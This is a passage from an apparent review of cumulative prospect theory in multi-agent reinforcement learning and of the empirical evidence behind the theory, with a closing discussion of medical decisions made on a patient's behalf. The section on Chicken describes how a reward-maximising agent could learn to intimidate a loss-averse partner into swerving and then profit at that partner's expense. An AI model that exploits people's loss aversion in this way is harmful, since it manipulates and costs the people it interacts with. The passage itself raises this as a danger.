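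Tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following don't measure whether KTO affects a model's risk attitudes. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model with KTO and another with DPO on the same responses, then offer both copies gambles that vary the probabilities and describe the same outcomes as gains or losses. They would also need to test the original model, which may already have learned human-like answers to such questions from its training text. If, over several training runs, the KTO copy's choices moved closer to people's than the DPO copy's did, that would be evidence that the loss function itself had an effect.

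## Several learning agents with CPT objectives in one environment

Most of the agents described so far learned in environments with fixed probabilities. When several agents learn together, each agent's policy is part of the others' environment. If one agent gives extra weight to a rare danger and changes its policy, the others face different risks and adjust their policies too.

Agents learning in the same environment can settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. If the agents maximise CPT-values instead of expected payoffs, the equilibrium can change, and some games no longer have one.

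### An equilibrium that moves and one that vanishes

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use a two-player game that Jack Ochs studied experimentally in 1995. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 goes down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Neither player can safely stick to one action, because the other would exploit it. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 goes up and $q$ the probability that player 2 goes left. If both maximize expected payoff, player 1 is willing to mix only if up and down are equally good, so $4q=1-q$ and $q=0.2$. Player 2 is willing to mix only if $1-p=p$, so $p=0.5$. Waldner and colleagues print these two numbers in reverse order. At this equilibrium, player 1 earns an average of 0.80 per round and player 2 earns 0.50.

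Now suppose that both players have the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 0. Player 1 finds the two rows equally good when

$$w^+(q)\,4^{0.88}=w^+(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Bigl(\frac{1-q}{q}\Bigr)^{0.61}=4^{0.88}\quad\text{and}\quad q\approx0.12 .$$

Player 2 can only win 1 or nothing, so its CPT-value rises and falls with its chance of winning, and $p$ stays at 0.5. Player 1's attitude to risk therefore changes player 2's behaviour but not player 1's own. Because player 1 overvalues a small chance of winning 4, player 2 has to go left less often to stop player 1 from always going up. This lowers player 1's average payoff to 0.68, while player 2 still earns 0.50.

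This calculation compares the rows one at a time. As in Lepel and Barakat's bandits, a mixture can be worth more than either of its parts. At $q=0.12$ each row is worth 0.69 to player 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 0.76. If player 1 counts the coin toss as part of the gamble, the equilibrium is at $q\approx0.14$ instead.

With losses, the coin toss has the opposite effect. Suppose player 1 loses 4 or 1 in the cells where it used to win 4 or 1, and player 2 wins 1 in those two cells and nothing elsewhere. The equilibrium for expected payoffs is again $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$. With the 1992 parameters, player 1 values both rows at −1.62 when $q\approx0.15$, but values the coin toss at −1.78. It therefore prefers to pick a row outright, as it does at every other value of $q$. Player 2 would respond with the column where that row loses, and player 1 would then switch rows,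 so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

One remedy is an equilibrium in beliefs. The probabilities then describe what each player expects the other to do. Each action in the mixture must be as good for the player as any other action, but the mixture itself need not be. Under this definition, the game with losses has an equilibrium at $p=0.5$ and $q\approx0.15$. Waldner and colleagues take the idea from Leclerc's 2014 thesis on prospect theory in games. They report that Leclerc found no ordinary equilibrium for prospect-theory players in Ochs' game, but did find an equilibrium in beliefs at about $p=0.5$ and $q=0.05$. Both findings differ from the results above for a reference point of 0 and the 1992 parameters, so a designer can't predict where CPT agents will settle without specifying the reference point and parameters.

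Some games have too many equilibria. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies agents that share a collective benefit but evaluate their individual costs with a prospect-theory value function. The paper adds a small term to the shared benefit so that the modified game has a single equilibrium, which is approximately an equilibrium of the original game. Its learning method converges to the modified game's equilibrium with the help of a coordinator that passes on aggregate information.

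Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi show in *A Behavioral Economics Approach to Principled Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that combining two human-like traits, risk aversion and bounded rationality, makes a class of equilibria tractable to compute in games where Nash equilibria may not be. Their agents are risk-averse, whereas CPT agents also seek risk in some situations.

### Loss aversion in a network of agents

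*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* had already used a complete model of the environment to apply CPT at every step of games such as one in which two people leave a room without colliding. In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) wanted agents to learn without knowing one another's policies or the reward function. In a network aggregative Markov game, the agents share a state, and each agent's reward depends on its own action and a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. An agent can observe this sum and treat it as another random part of the environment.

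Each agent estimates the value of a state by sampling its own action, its neighbours' actions and the next state many times, then applying the CPT estimator of Jie and colleagues to the resulting totals. It then adjusts its policy along an estimated gradient, which does require knowing the transition probabilities. Ghaemi and colleagues chose a step-by-step objective because the agents act indefinitely, so there is no final return to evaluate. They point out that no cognitive research has established whether this version of CPT fits people's behaviour better than the whole-return version.

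They prove that the agents converge to a unique equilibrium under two strong assumptions about how each agent's value depends on all the policy parameters. They say that these assumptions are hard to verify in any experiment, and they did not expect their own experiment to reach the equilibrium of the theorem. Without the assumptions, they guarantee only a locally optimal policy for each agent. (The signs in the proof also need correcting, because the algorithm raises each agent's value while the proof lowers it.)

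The usual utility function violates another assumption, although Ghaemi and colleagues state that it holds. The assumption limits how much the CPT-value can magnify small differences in future value, and implies that $u^-(\gamma c)<c$ for every positive $c$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The curve they plot has an exponent of 0.65 and a $\lambda$ of 2.6. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.01$, $u^-(\gamma c)$ is 0.12, twelve times $c$. This happens because the utility function is infinitely steep at zero, which also produced false solutions in the single-agent case.

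The experiment has four agents, five states and three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Agent $i$ receives

$$R_i=R_i^{\text{self}}(s)+\sigma_i\,R_i^{\text{com}}(s)\,a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is its own action and $\sigma_i$ is the average action of the other three. The first term is usually close to 0.5. The coefficient $R_i^{\text{com}}$ is drawn uniformly from −2.5 to 2.5, so involvement with the others can bring a large gain or a large loss. An agent that chooses action 0 keeps the first term and avoids that risk.

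Ghaemi and colleagues compared four groups: all agents risk-neutral, all with $\lambda=2.6$, only agent 1 with $\lambda=2.6$, and agent 1 with $\lambda=3.2$ and the other three with $\lambda=2.6$. Averaged over eight runs, more loss-averse agents chose action 0 more often, which the researchers describe as social isolation. Only the comparison between the second and fourth groups isolates loss aversion, because the risk-neutral agents had no CPT objective and used an ordinary actor-critic algorithm with linear function approximation.

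Under the reward formula, one agent's caution can also affect the others. If the other three agents choose action 0, then $\sigma_i=0$ and agent $i$ gets the same immediate reward whatever it does. Even a risk-neutral agent then can't benefit from involvement, so a few loss-averse agents can remove both the risks and the opportunities for everyone else.

It is less clear why loss-averse agents should withdraw. The formula suggests that each state has a fixed coefficient, which agents can learn. In states where it is positive, the others' actions can't turn involvement into a loss, because $\sigma_i$ is never negative, so any agent should choose action 2 unless doing so leads to a worse next state. In states where it is negative, even a risk-neutral agent has an immediate reason to choose action 0. If the coefficient instead changes at random on every visit, involvement has an average benefit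 of zero, and loss-averse agents have good reason to avoid it. The description doesn't specify whether the coefficient was fixed or random.

### Pursuit, coverage and bidding

In 2023, Danis and colleagues proposed a multi-agent version of CPT Q-learning in which agents share weights. Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans*, moved to neural networks with CPT-MADDPG. This method extends MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent has an actor that chooses its actions from its own observations and a critic that sees all agents' observations and actions during training. The CPT-MADDPG paper carries the footer of the main proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, but Waldner and colleagues cite it as a workshop paper from that conference.

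According to the abstract, CPT enters both the actor and the critic, but in the printed equations the critic learns ordinary expected returns. CPT affects only the actor, whose gradient is multiplied by $e^{\nu\Phi}$, where $\Phi$ is the CPT-value of the returns in the current batch and $\nu$ is a constant. With $\nu=1$, a CPT-value of −1 multiplies the update by 0.37 and a value of 1 multiplies it by 2.7. Because this factor is positive and the same for every action in the batch, the agent still follows the gradient of expected return, at a speed that depends on CPT. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales gradients by their recent size, which removes part of that effect. In other passages, the critic's targets include CPT utilities, which would change the agents' preferences, so the paper leaves some doubt about what the code optimised.

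Lalmohammed and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. In the first, a predator chases prey around obstacles and receives a reward of 10 for each catch. In the second, agents try to cover landmarks without colliding. The third is an auction. Each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, between 0 and 100, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

They describe "moderate" CPT as risk-seeking and "extreme" CPT as risk-averse, but the labels refer to different settings in different tasks:

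| Task | Setting | Gain and loss exponents | $\lambda$ | Reported result compared with ordinary MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Moderate | 0.90, 0.60 | 1.5 | Occasional spikes in reward |
| Pursuit | Extreme | 0.88, 0.88 | 2.25 | Slower learning, less variation, lower average reward |
| Coverage | Moderate | 0.88, 0.88 | 2.25 | Faster early learning, similar final coverage |
| Coverage | Extreme | 0.70, 0.95 | 2.5 | Much lower final coverage |

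The 1992 exponents and loss aversion are thus labelled "extreme" in pursuit and "moderate" in coverage. Learning with them was slower in one task and faster in the other, so neither effect is a general consequence of human-like parameters. A predator's rewards are 10 or 0, never negative, so $\lambda$ can't affect the value of its returns when the reference point is 0, although the researchers attribute the cautious predator's results to loss aversion.

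In two further tests on the coverage task, agents that could see one another's utilities coordinated as well as before, even when one was risk-averse and the other risk-seeking. Letting agents adjust their own CPT parameters during training made rewards oscillate, with variance more than 50% higher than the baseline's.

The auction experiment compared three CPT bidders with three risk-neutral ones. The CPT bidders most often bid close to the maximum. Their rewards were higher at first but later fell below zero. Lalmohammed and colleagues interpret this as the overbidding that an earlier paper found in CPT-modelled bidders.

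Maximising a CPT-value can't explain bids above the bidder's own value. Suppose six risk-neutral bidders compete and one of them values the item at 60. In equilibrium that bidder bids 50. A CPT bidder might bid more than 50 to improve its chance of winning, but it should never bid more than 60. Such a bid can only lose money or get nothing, so a bid of 60, which can't lose money, is at least as good in every case, and CPT respects dominance. Bidders that keep losing money have probably failed to learn their objective.

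*Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* uses no human data in training and no human participants in evaluation. Even the auction's benchmark comes from bidders modelled with CPT, so a match would show that two CPT models produce similar results, but not that either resembles people.

### Simulated humans against expected-reward agents

Waldner and colleagues also used a model to represent people, but their agents compete with ordinary reinforcement learning agents. They say they don't aim to predict how humans and AI will behave. Their "AI" agent learns to maximise its average reward. A "learning human" learns the same kind of values but applies CPT with the 1992 parameters when it chooses an action. An "aware human" knows all the payoffs and assumes its opponent will make the best response to whatever it does.

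Each pair played seven two-player games for 50,000 rounds, either with no memory or with a memory of the last two rounds. The reference point followed the human's recent payoffs, the opponent's recent payoffs or the human's own estimate of what the game was worth. These are the results when the AI faced the learning human in the five classic games:

| Game | No memory | Memory of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
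| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both defect |
| Matching Pennies | Learning human ahead | Even, apart from a 10% advantage for the AI under one reference rule |
| Stag Hunt | Equal payoffs | Equal payoffs |
| Battle of the Sexes | AI ahead | Even or AI ahead |
| Chicken | Learning human ahead under two of the three reference rules | Even under two of the three reference rules |

The AI had an advantage mainly in Battle of the Sexes. In this game both players want to choose the same action, but one shared choice gives the first player 3 and the second player 2, and the other gives the reverse. Without memory, and under two of the reference rules, the learning human accepted the AI's favourite about 90% of the time and chose its own the rest of the time. If the AI always plays its favourite, it averages 2.7 and the human 1.8, each 10% less than if the human always accepted the AI's choice.

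Waldner and colleagues found that the human's learned values were far above its reference point, so both actions looked like gains. Loss aversion therefore doesn't explain this behaviour. The utility curve is flatter that far above the reference point, so the difference between the actions seems small. When two actions differ by less than 0.1 in value, a tie-breaking rule makes the agent choose almost at random, which could produce the 10%. The underlying mismatch is that these two reference points track the payoffs of single rounds, while the learned values add up future rewards.

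In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while playing safe together gives each 1. Without memory, two AI agents that maximize expected reward ended up playing safe. An AI agent and a learning human modeled with prospect theory cooperated under two of the three reference rules, so the AI agent usually did better with the human than with a copy of itself.

The aware human beat learning agents in both Battle of the Sexes and Chicken because it stuck to its favourite action and forced them to adapt. This advantage does not come from CPT, since an expected-payoff player that made the same assumption about its opponent would choose the same actions. When two aware humans played each other, they never coordinated in Battle of the Sexes and crashed in every round of Chicken.

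The other two games were meant to test whether CPT players fail to reach an equilibrium. In Ochs' game without memory, CPT changed nearly half of the human's choices under two reference rules, far more than in any other game. Some pairs settled near $p=0.5$ and $q=0.1$, others near an even split for both players. The last game, attributed to the economist Vincent Crawford, is supposed to have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. Waldner and colleagues treat the agents' failure to mix as confirmation that CPT players can't reach the mixed equilibrium. But in the matrix they print, each player has an action that is better whatever the other does, so any competent agent should stick to it, as the expected-reward agents also did.

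### Exploiting a loss-averse partner

These results don't show that an expected-reward agent can systematically exploit a prospect-theory partner, and Waldner and colleagues see no clear advantage for the AI in Chicken. A direct calculation for that game suggests a danger that their experiments may not have revealed. In Chicken, each player can swerve or keep going. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other wins 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10.

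A partner that maximises its expected payoff swerves if it thinks the agent will keep going more than 10% of the time. For a CPT partner with the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 0, the threshold is about 1.8%. It rises to 5.5% if $\lambda$ is reduced to 1, so loss aversion accounts for much of the difference. An agent can therefore make a CPT partner swerve with only a weak threat. Once the partner always swerves, the agent can keep going and win 1 every round at no risk, while the partner loses 1.

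The agent doesn't need to know any psychology to do this, since a learner that maximises its reward could discover it by trial and error. A model of the partner's risk attitude, like the one in Smith and Zhang's agent, might help it learn this faster. The agent could use the model to avoid frightening a partner or to frighten it with less effort. Lalmohammed and colleagues warn about trading systems that exploit people's loss aversion in this way.

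Giving the agent the partner's risk attitude protects the partner only while the agent is unsure what the partner will do. Early in training, an agent with the 1992 parameters would also swerve if it estimated the chance of a crash at more than 1.8%. But if the partner learns to swerve first, the agent can keep going for a sure gain of 1. Loss aversion gives the agent no reason to pass up that gain, because the loss falls on the partner and the agent's CPT-value covers only its own outcomes.

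The experiments of Waldner and colleagues offer little evidence of protection either. In Stag Hunt without memory, replacing the AI with a second learning human made no difference under two of the reference rules because both kinds of pair cooperated. Under the third, the AI and the human played safe and got 1 each, while two learning humans mixed the two actions evenly, which pays about 1.5 each. This small improvement, seen in one game, comes from better coordination rather than from either player sparing the other a loss.

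To protect the partner in Chicken, the agent's objective would have to include the partner's outcome. The partner's loss of 1 has a CPT-value of −2.25, so an agent that adds a weighted version of this value to its own payoff would swerve if the weight exceeded 0.44. With the undistorted loss, the weight would have to exceed 1. The agent then uses CPT to measure the partner's loss and can keep an ordinary attitude to its own risks. But a partner that also learns could discover that the agent always swerves and start to keep going, and the agent would then lose 1 in every round.

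## How well CPT describes the people an agent is meant to match

The partner in Chicken swerves at a 1.8% risk of a crash because its CPT parameters come from the choices 25 students made between gambles for money. Most of the agents described so far take their parameters from the same students' choices. Those gambles had two possible outcomes with stated probabilities, and the people around a robot or a trading program seldom face risks in that form.

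### What the 1992 estimates rest on

The students had no special training in decision theory, and Tversky and Kahneman paid them a flat 25 dollars to evaluate gambles that nobody played. On a typical trial, a computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of 150 dollars and a 75% chance of 50 dollars, beside seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the point where the student switched, which served as the gamble's cash value.

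The answers were noisy. When a gamble came up again in a later session, the correlation between the two cash values averaged only 0.55. People also differed from one another. Of the 25, 22 fit the whole pattern, avoiding risk with likely gains and unlikely losses and taking risks with unlikely gains and likely losses. One of the other three took the risk in only 16% of choices with a small chance of a gain, but in 80% of those with a small chance of a loss. An agent with the median parameters would go against this student's preferences by buying both lottery tickets and insurance.

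The lowest probability in the study was 1%, where the data are especially thin. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing 200 dollars as bad as a sure loss of 3 dollars, and a 1% chance of losing 400 as bad as a sure loss of 14. The fitted parameters give 5.1 and 10.2. Doubling the possible loss made the students' equivalent sure loss almost five times as large, which the model's formulas cannot reproduce with any parameters.

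Estimates of people's risk preferences also depend on how the questions are asked. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues had 550 participants choose from lists of options, and varied the options in the middle of each list. Because people tend to compromise on the middle, the estimated risk parameters changed with the list. *Cumulative prospect theory functional menagerie* (2006) compared the formulas researchers have used for CPT's functions and rejected one common combination. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, allowed some choices in an experiment to follow expected utility theory and others to follow prospect theory, and found support for both.

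Higher stakes don't remove the overweighting of small stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. On average, they priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they were much less cautious about likely gains than the 1992 parameters predict. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the procedure, which asked for selling prices, because people usually set these higher than the cash values inferred from their choices.

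### The 1979 choices in 19 countries

The qualitative patterns have held up well. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) reviewed a large body of evidence that people's risk preferences depend nonlinearly on probabilities. In the largest direct replication, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 results matched the originals, but 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were weaker than in 1979.

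The replication also compared pairs of problems that together reveal a departure from expected utility, and 12 of the 13 comparisons gave the expected result. The exception was a test of the reflection effect, where respondents were almost evenly split between the two gambles for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse. Across all countries and comparisons, the reflection effect replicated 73% of the time, while the other effects replicated everywhere. A switch from safe to risky choices, which Lepel and Barakat treat as the hallmark of a CPT agent, is therefore the least reliable of these effects in people.

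Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory can account for 91% of people's answers to these pairs. Random answers would score about 75%, because two choices with two options each give four possible answer patterns, and only one counts against the theory. The share of answer pairs that fit prospect theory but not expected utility is more informative. It was 47%, compared with 25% for random answers. That is well above chance, but about half of the pairs did not show the effect, so an agent that follows the majority's preference can still be wrong about an individual.

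These problems test the direction of a preference and don't estimate parameters. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used far more problems, nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. Prospect theory predicted people's choices better than expected utility did, and a model that let the utility and weighting functions change with the gambles on offer predicted them better still. A CPT agent uses the same two functions in every situation, which this evidence suggests is a simplification even for gambles in a laboratory.

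### Do people weight outcomes by rank?

None of this shows that people use cumulative weights. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) tested that part of the theory by itself. For example, a gamble might pay $X$ with probability 0.4, 24 dollars with probability 0.3 and 18 dollars with probability 0.3. If the 24 is raised by 5 dollars, the largest cut to the 18 that a person would accept in exchange shows how much weight they give to the 24 relative to the 18.

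Under CPT, the weight on the 24 depends on whether $X$ is above or below 24. With the 1992 curve, it is $w^+(0.7)-w^+(0.4)=0.164$ if $X$ is 30 and $w^+(0.3)=0.318$ if $X$ is 20. The weight on the 18 is 0.466 in both cases. If utility is roughly linear over such small amounts, CPT predicts that people will give up about 1.80 dollars when $X$ is 30 and 3.40 when $X$ is 20. On average, they gave up 4.34 and 4.32 dollars, respectively.

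Across all the probabilities tested, the weights changed by at most 3%, whereas conventionally fitted CPT predicted changes of 22% to 46%. A straight weighting function would explain the lack of change, but not how the same participants responded to changes in probability. They seem to distort each probability separately, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory.

In another test, Bernheim and Sprenger split one prize into two nearly equal prizes, each with half the probability. If people weight each outcome's probability separately, they should find the split gamble more attractive, while CPT predicts almost no difference. Participants valued the split gamble less, contrary to both predictions. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand.

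Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the experiment had measured shortcuts instead of preferences. Wakker (2023) developed the objection in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*. Participants made many choices between complicated gambles that differed by only a few dollars, and they could easily ignore the outcome $X$ that both gambles shared. An earlier experiment by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg used differences of at least 20 euros and did find that rank mattered, although some of its other results contradicted CPT.

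Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, had already answered the main objections with seven new versions of the test and almost 700 participants. The new versions included training with the probabilities, far fewer decisions, stakes up to 16 times as high (the highest were hypothetical), and pairs of gambles with no shared outcome. Averaged over all seven, the weights again changed by only a few percent. When $X$ crossed the middle outcome, the largest change was about 15%, in the opposite direction from CPT's prediction.

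Another defence, in Wakker's online appendix (2022), is that the main experiment tested for rank dependence where researchers already knew it to be weak. This may rescue the general theory but not the 1992 curve, under which the weight on the 24 nearly doubles. Wakker (2024) later accused Bernheim and Sprenger of using fallacies and miscitations to cover up earlier mistakes. The new experiments address most of the practical objections, so the evidence that people use ranks in three-outcome gambles now looks weak.

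Weighting each probability separately would give far too much total weight to an agent's finely divided returns. Cumulative weights may therefore be necessary for a sensible objective, even if they describe people badly.

### Is loss aversion general?

Some researchers, including Ert and Erev (2013), doubt that people are loss-averse when the stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* disputes their evidence. These researchers rely on the 1979 definition, under which loss-averse people reject even bets for equal sums. That definition was adequate for the original theory, which used the same weighting function for gains and losses. Under CPT, an agent with $\lambda=1$ and the other 1992 parameters would also reject every such bet, because it gives an even chance of a loss more weight than an even chance of a gain. Whether people take even bets is therefore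 not enough to determine $\lambda$.

Different curvature for gains and losses can also look like an effect of stake size. Suppose a person's utility has an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, with $\lambda=1.2$ when amounts are in dollars. A loss of 1 dollar then counts 1.2 times as much as an equal gain, and a loss of 100 dollars counts 1.9 times as much. Recording the same amounts in cents lowers $\lambda$ to 0.76, although the person hasn't changed. A learning agent's rewards have no natural unit, so copying $\lambda$ from a study with unequal exponents would give the agent an arbitrary degree of loss aversion. The 1992 medians avoid this problem because both exponents are 0.88.

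The range of amounts in an experiment may also affect estimates of loss aversion. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), Walasek and Stewart found that people who saw a wider range of losses than of gains behaved as if gains counted for more than losses. Critics replied that the groups had chosen between different gambles, so the groups' estimates were not comparable. Neither dispute gives a reason to expect a $\lambda$ of 2.25 among drivers or pedestrians.

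### When people learn the odds by experience

All these experiments told people the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave half of their 100 students the usual descriptions. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it, at no cost. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. The table shows how many students took the gamble in the four problems with a sure alternative, and what an agent with the 1992 parameters would do:

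| Gamble | Sure alternative | Gambled after a description | Gambled after sampling | 1992 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% | Takes the sure gain |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% | Gambles |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% | Gambles |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% | Takes the sure loss |

The agent agrees with the majority of students in three of the four problems when the students read a description, but in none when they learned by sampling. Students who sampled chose as if they gave rare events too little weight. In the last row, most of them risked the unlikely large loss that the agent would pay to avoid.

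Fox and Hadar replied in *Decisions from Experience = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* (2006) that most of the reversal comes from which outcomes people see when they sample. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a probability of 10% fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. A student who never sees the loss of 32 can't overweight its small probability, but may still distort the observed frequencies as prospect theory predicts.

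*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) supports much of this reply. It covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when there was almost no sampling error. People also seemed to weight probabilities differently after sampling when one option was risky and the other safe. The size of the gap depended on the kind of problem, so a designer could not apply Hertwig and colleagues' figures as a correction everywhere.

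For agents that share an environment with people, this evidence matters more than the argument about ranks. No one tells pedestrians the probability that a delivery robot will brake suddenly. If it is 2% per encounter, 67% of pedestrians will not have seen it happen after 20 encounters, and many of them will walk close to the robot as if it never did. The 1992 curve gives this 2% chance a weight of roughly three times its probability. A robot that used the curve to predict these pedestrians would expect them to stay farther away than they do, and might not leave itself enough room to stop.

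The other third have seen at least one sudden stop in 20 encounters, so the risk looks to them like 5% or more. Some may start to avoid the robot and then gain no more experience that could correct the estimate. A single weighting curve, even one fitted to the whole group, would miss this division. To predict an individual, the robot would need to model what that person has seen. If the manufacturer posted the true risk on a sign, the same people would be closer to the students who read descriptions, and the 1992 curve might be a reasonable guess.

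### Finding the reference point as it moves

Whether loss aversion affects a choice can depend on the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize $x$ would make an even chance of −50 or $x$ dollars as attractive as an even chance of −20 or 50 dollars. The median answer was 112, so the students wanted 62 dollars more in the better outcome to make up for 30 dollars less in the worse one. They then added 70 dollars to the known amounts, so the choice was between 20 or $x$ and 50 or 120. The median answer was now 149, so 29 dollars more made up for the same 30 dollars less. A designer who sets the reference point 70 dollars too high or too low could therefore give an agent the wrong attitude to an otherwise identical trade-off.

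CPT doesn't specify where the reference point lies. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) compared several rules for it, with stakes of up to a week's salary. The most common reference points were the status quo and the largest amount a person could be sure of getting. They found little support for expectations as reference points. Bernheim and Sprenger's results also count against an influential theory in which people compare each outcome with all the outcomes they had thought might happen. That theory predicts changes similar to those CPT predicts when an outcome's rank changes, but these did not occur.

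In a long task, choices also depend on when the reference point moves. Suppose a person has lost 10 and can now accept an even bet to win or lose another 10. With the 1992 parameters, they take the bet if they still compare outcomes with their starting position, as the agent did when it recalculated while behind. If they have accepted the loss and compare outcomes with their present position, stopping is worth 0 and betting is worth −4.6, so they stop.

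People seem to carry earlier losses forward in some cases and reset their reference point in others. Kahneman and Tversky cite evidence that bets on long shots become more popular over a day at the races, which suggests that many gamblers still measure gains and losses from what they had that morning. In *The Realization Effect* (2016), Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss, but less once the money had changed hands. By this account, an agent that predicts a person's choices has to know which losses the person regards as final.

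Reinforcement learning has no counterpart to that distinction. The programmer decides where an episode ends, and an agent with a whole-return objective usually keeps one reference point until the end. Waldner and colleagues let the reference point follow recent payoffs, but they chose the rules without data on how quickly people adapt. A commuter who loses ten minutes at one junction may try to make up the time at the next, or may have accepted the loss by then, and we would predict different behavior in each case.

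Recent work on repeated human choices doesn't yet supply the missing parameters. In the bracing experiment by Lin, Yang and colleagues, participants saw the probability of a push on a screen and also felt how often the push came, so the study can't separate the effects of described and experienced odds. Its model also gave success and failure fixed values, so it can't represent a reference point that moves with a run of bad luck. A study that could guide designers would show one group the odds and have another learn them by doing the same task. It would also vary whether early losses were settled before the next choice, and test the fitted model on later choices by the same people.

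## Whether an agent should copy, correct or only predict human risk attitudes

Even a perfect model of a person's choices wouldn't settle what an agent should do on that person's behalf. A robot that only predicts risk attitudes, like the cup-stacking robot, can leave the decision to the person. Deciding what the agent should do is harder when nobody can ask the person, or when the agent has to act before anyone can answer.

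Suppose a medical robot must decide whether to perform a procedure on an unconscious patient who will otherwise be ill for another 10 days. The procedure has a 99% chance of ending the illness at once and a 1% chance of a complication that adds 600 days. On average, it shortens the illness by 3.9 days. The patient once answered a long survey about risky choices, and the answers fit the 1992 parameters.

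### Copying the patient's attitude

Lepel and Barakat aim to align an agent's behaviour with given preferences, which they encode in the utility and weighting functions. The case for this approach is that people have to live with the outcomes, and an agent that ignores their aversion to losses will impose risks they would refuse.

A robot that copies this patient's attitude lets the illness run its course. If the reference point is the 10 days of illness the patient expects, the likely recovery adds 6.9 to the CPT-value and the complication subtracts 24.9. The total is −17.9, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

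A hospital that used the procedure on 10,000 such patients would almost certainly save days overall, about 39,000 of them. But roughly 100 patients would each lose 600 days, and other people's quick recoveries wouldn't compensate them. If the patient would have refused the risk for this reason, the overall saving is a weak reason to overrule the refusal.

Copying is harder to defend when a person's attitude depends on how someone describes the choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who received the mug and then decided whether to sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, so the difference seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us which value is wrong. An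 agent that copies the students would have to use one of them.

The medical robot has the same problem. Suppose the complication adds 300 days instead of 600. The robot's choice then depends on what the patient compares outcomes with, even though the medical facts are the same. If the patient compares them with the expected 10 days of illness, the procedure has a CPT-value of −6.6, so the robot does nothing. If the patient compares them with full health, doing nothing is a sure loss of 10 days, worth −17.1. The procedure is then a 1% chance of losing 310 days, worth −13.9, so the robot goes ahead.

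### Correcting it

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed using prospect theory to work out what a person values and expected utility to decide what to do. Infante and colleagues describe the proposal as treating expected utility as the right standard for decisions, probability weighting as a bias in how people process chances, and loss aversion as a bias that comes from how a problem is framed. If possible, an interviewer should ask the person to reconsider inconsistent answers. The numerical correction is for cases where an interview is impossible, such as when the patient is unconscious.

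The biases matter because analysts infer people's utilities from their choices between gambles. Suppose our patient values every healthy day equally, but weights probabilities and losses as in the 1992 estimates. An analyst asks how many guaranteed extra healthy days would be as good as a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise none, and the patient answers 42. The analyst then asks what chance of 100 days, and otherwise none, would be as good as a guaranteed 42. If the patient thinks of the 42 days as already secured, taking the gamble means either gaining 58 days or losing 42, and the patient answers 70%.

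Under expected utility, the answers imply both that 42 days are worth 50% as much as 100 days and that they are worth 70% as much. Correcting both answers for probability weighting, and the second for loss aversion as well, changes both figures to 42%. When Bleichrodt and colleagues applied similar corrections in an experiment, the discrepancies between the two methods disappeared.

That result supports prospect theory as a description of how people answer such questions. It doesn't show that the patient would be wrong to refuse the procedure, because a model can predict a preference accurately whether or not the preference is a mistake. The size of the correction came from existing prospect theory estimates, which may not fit a given patient.

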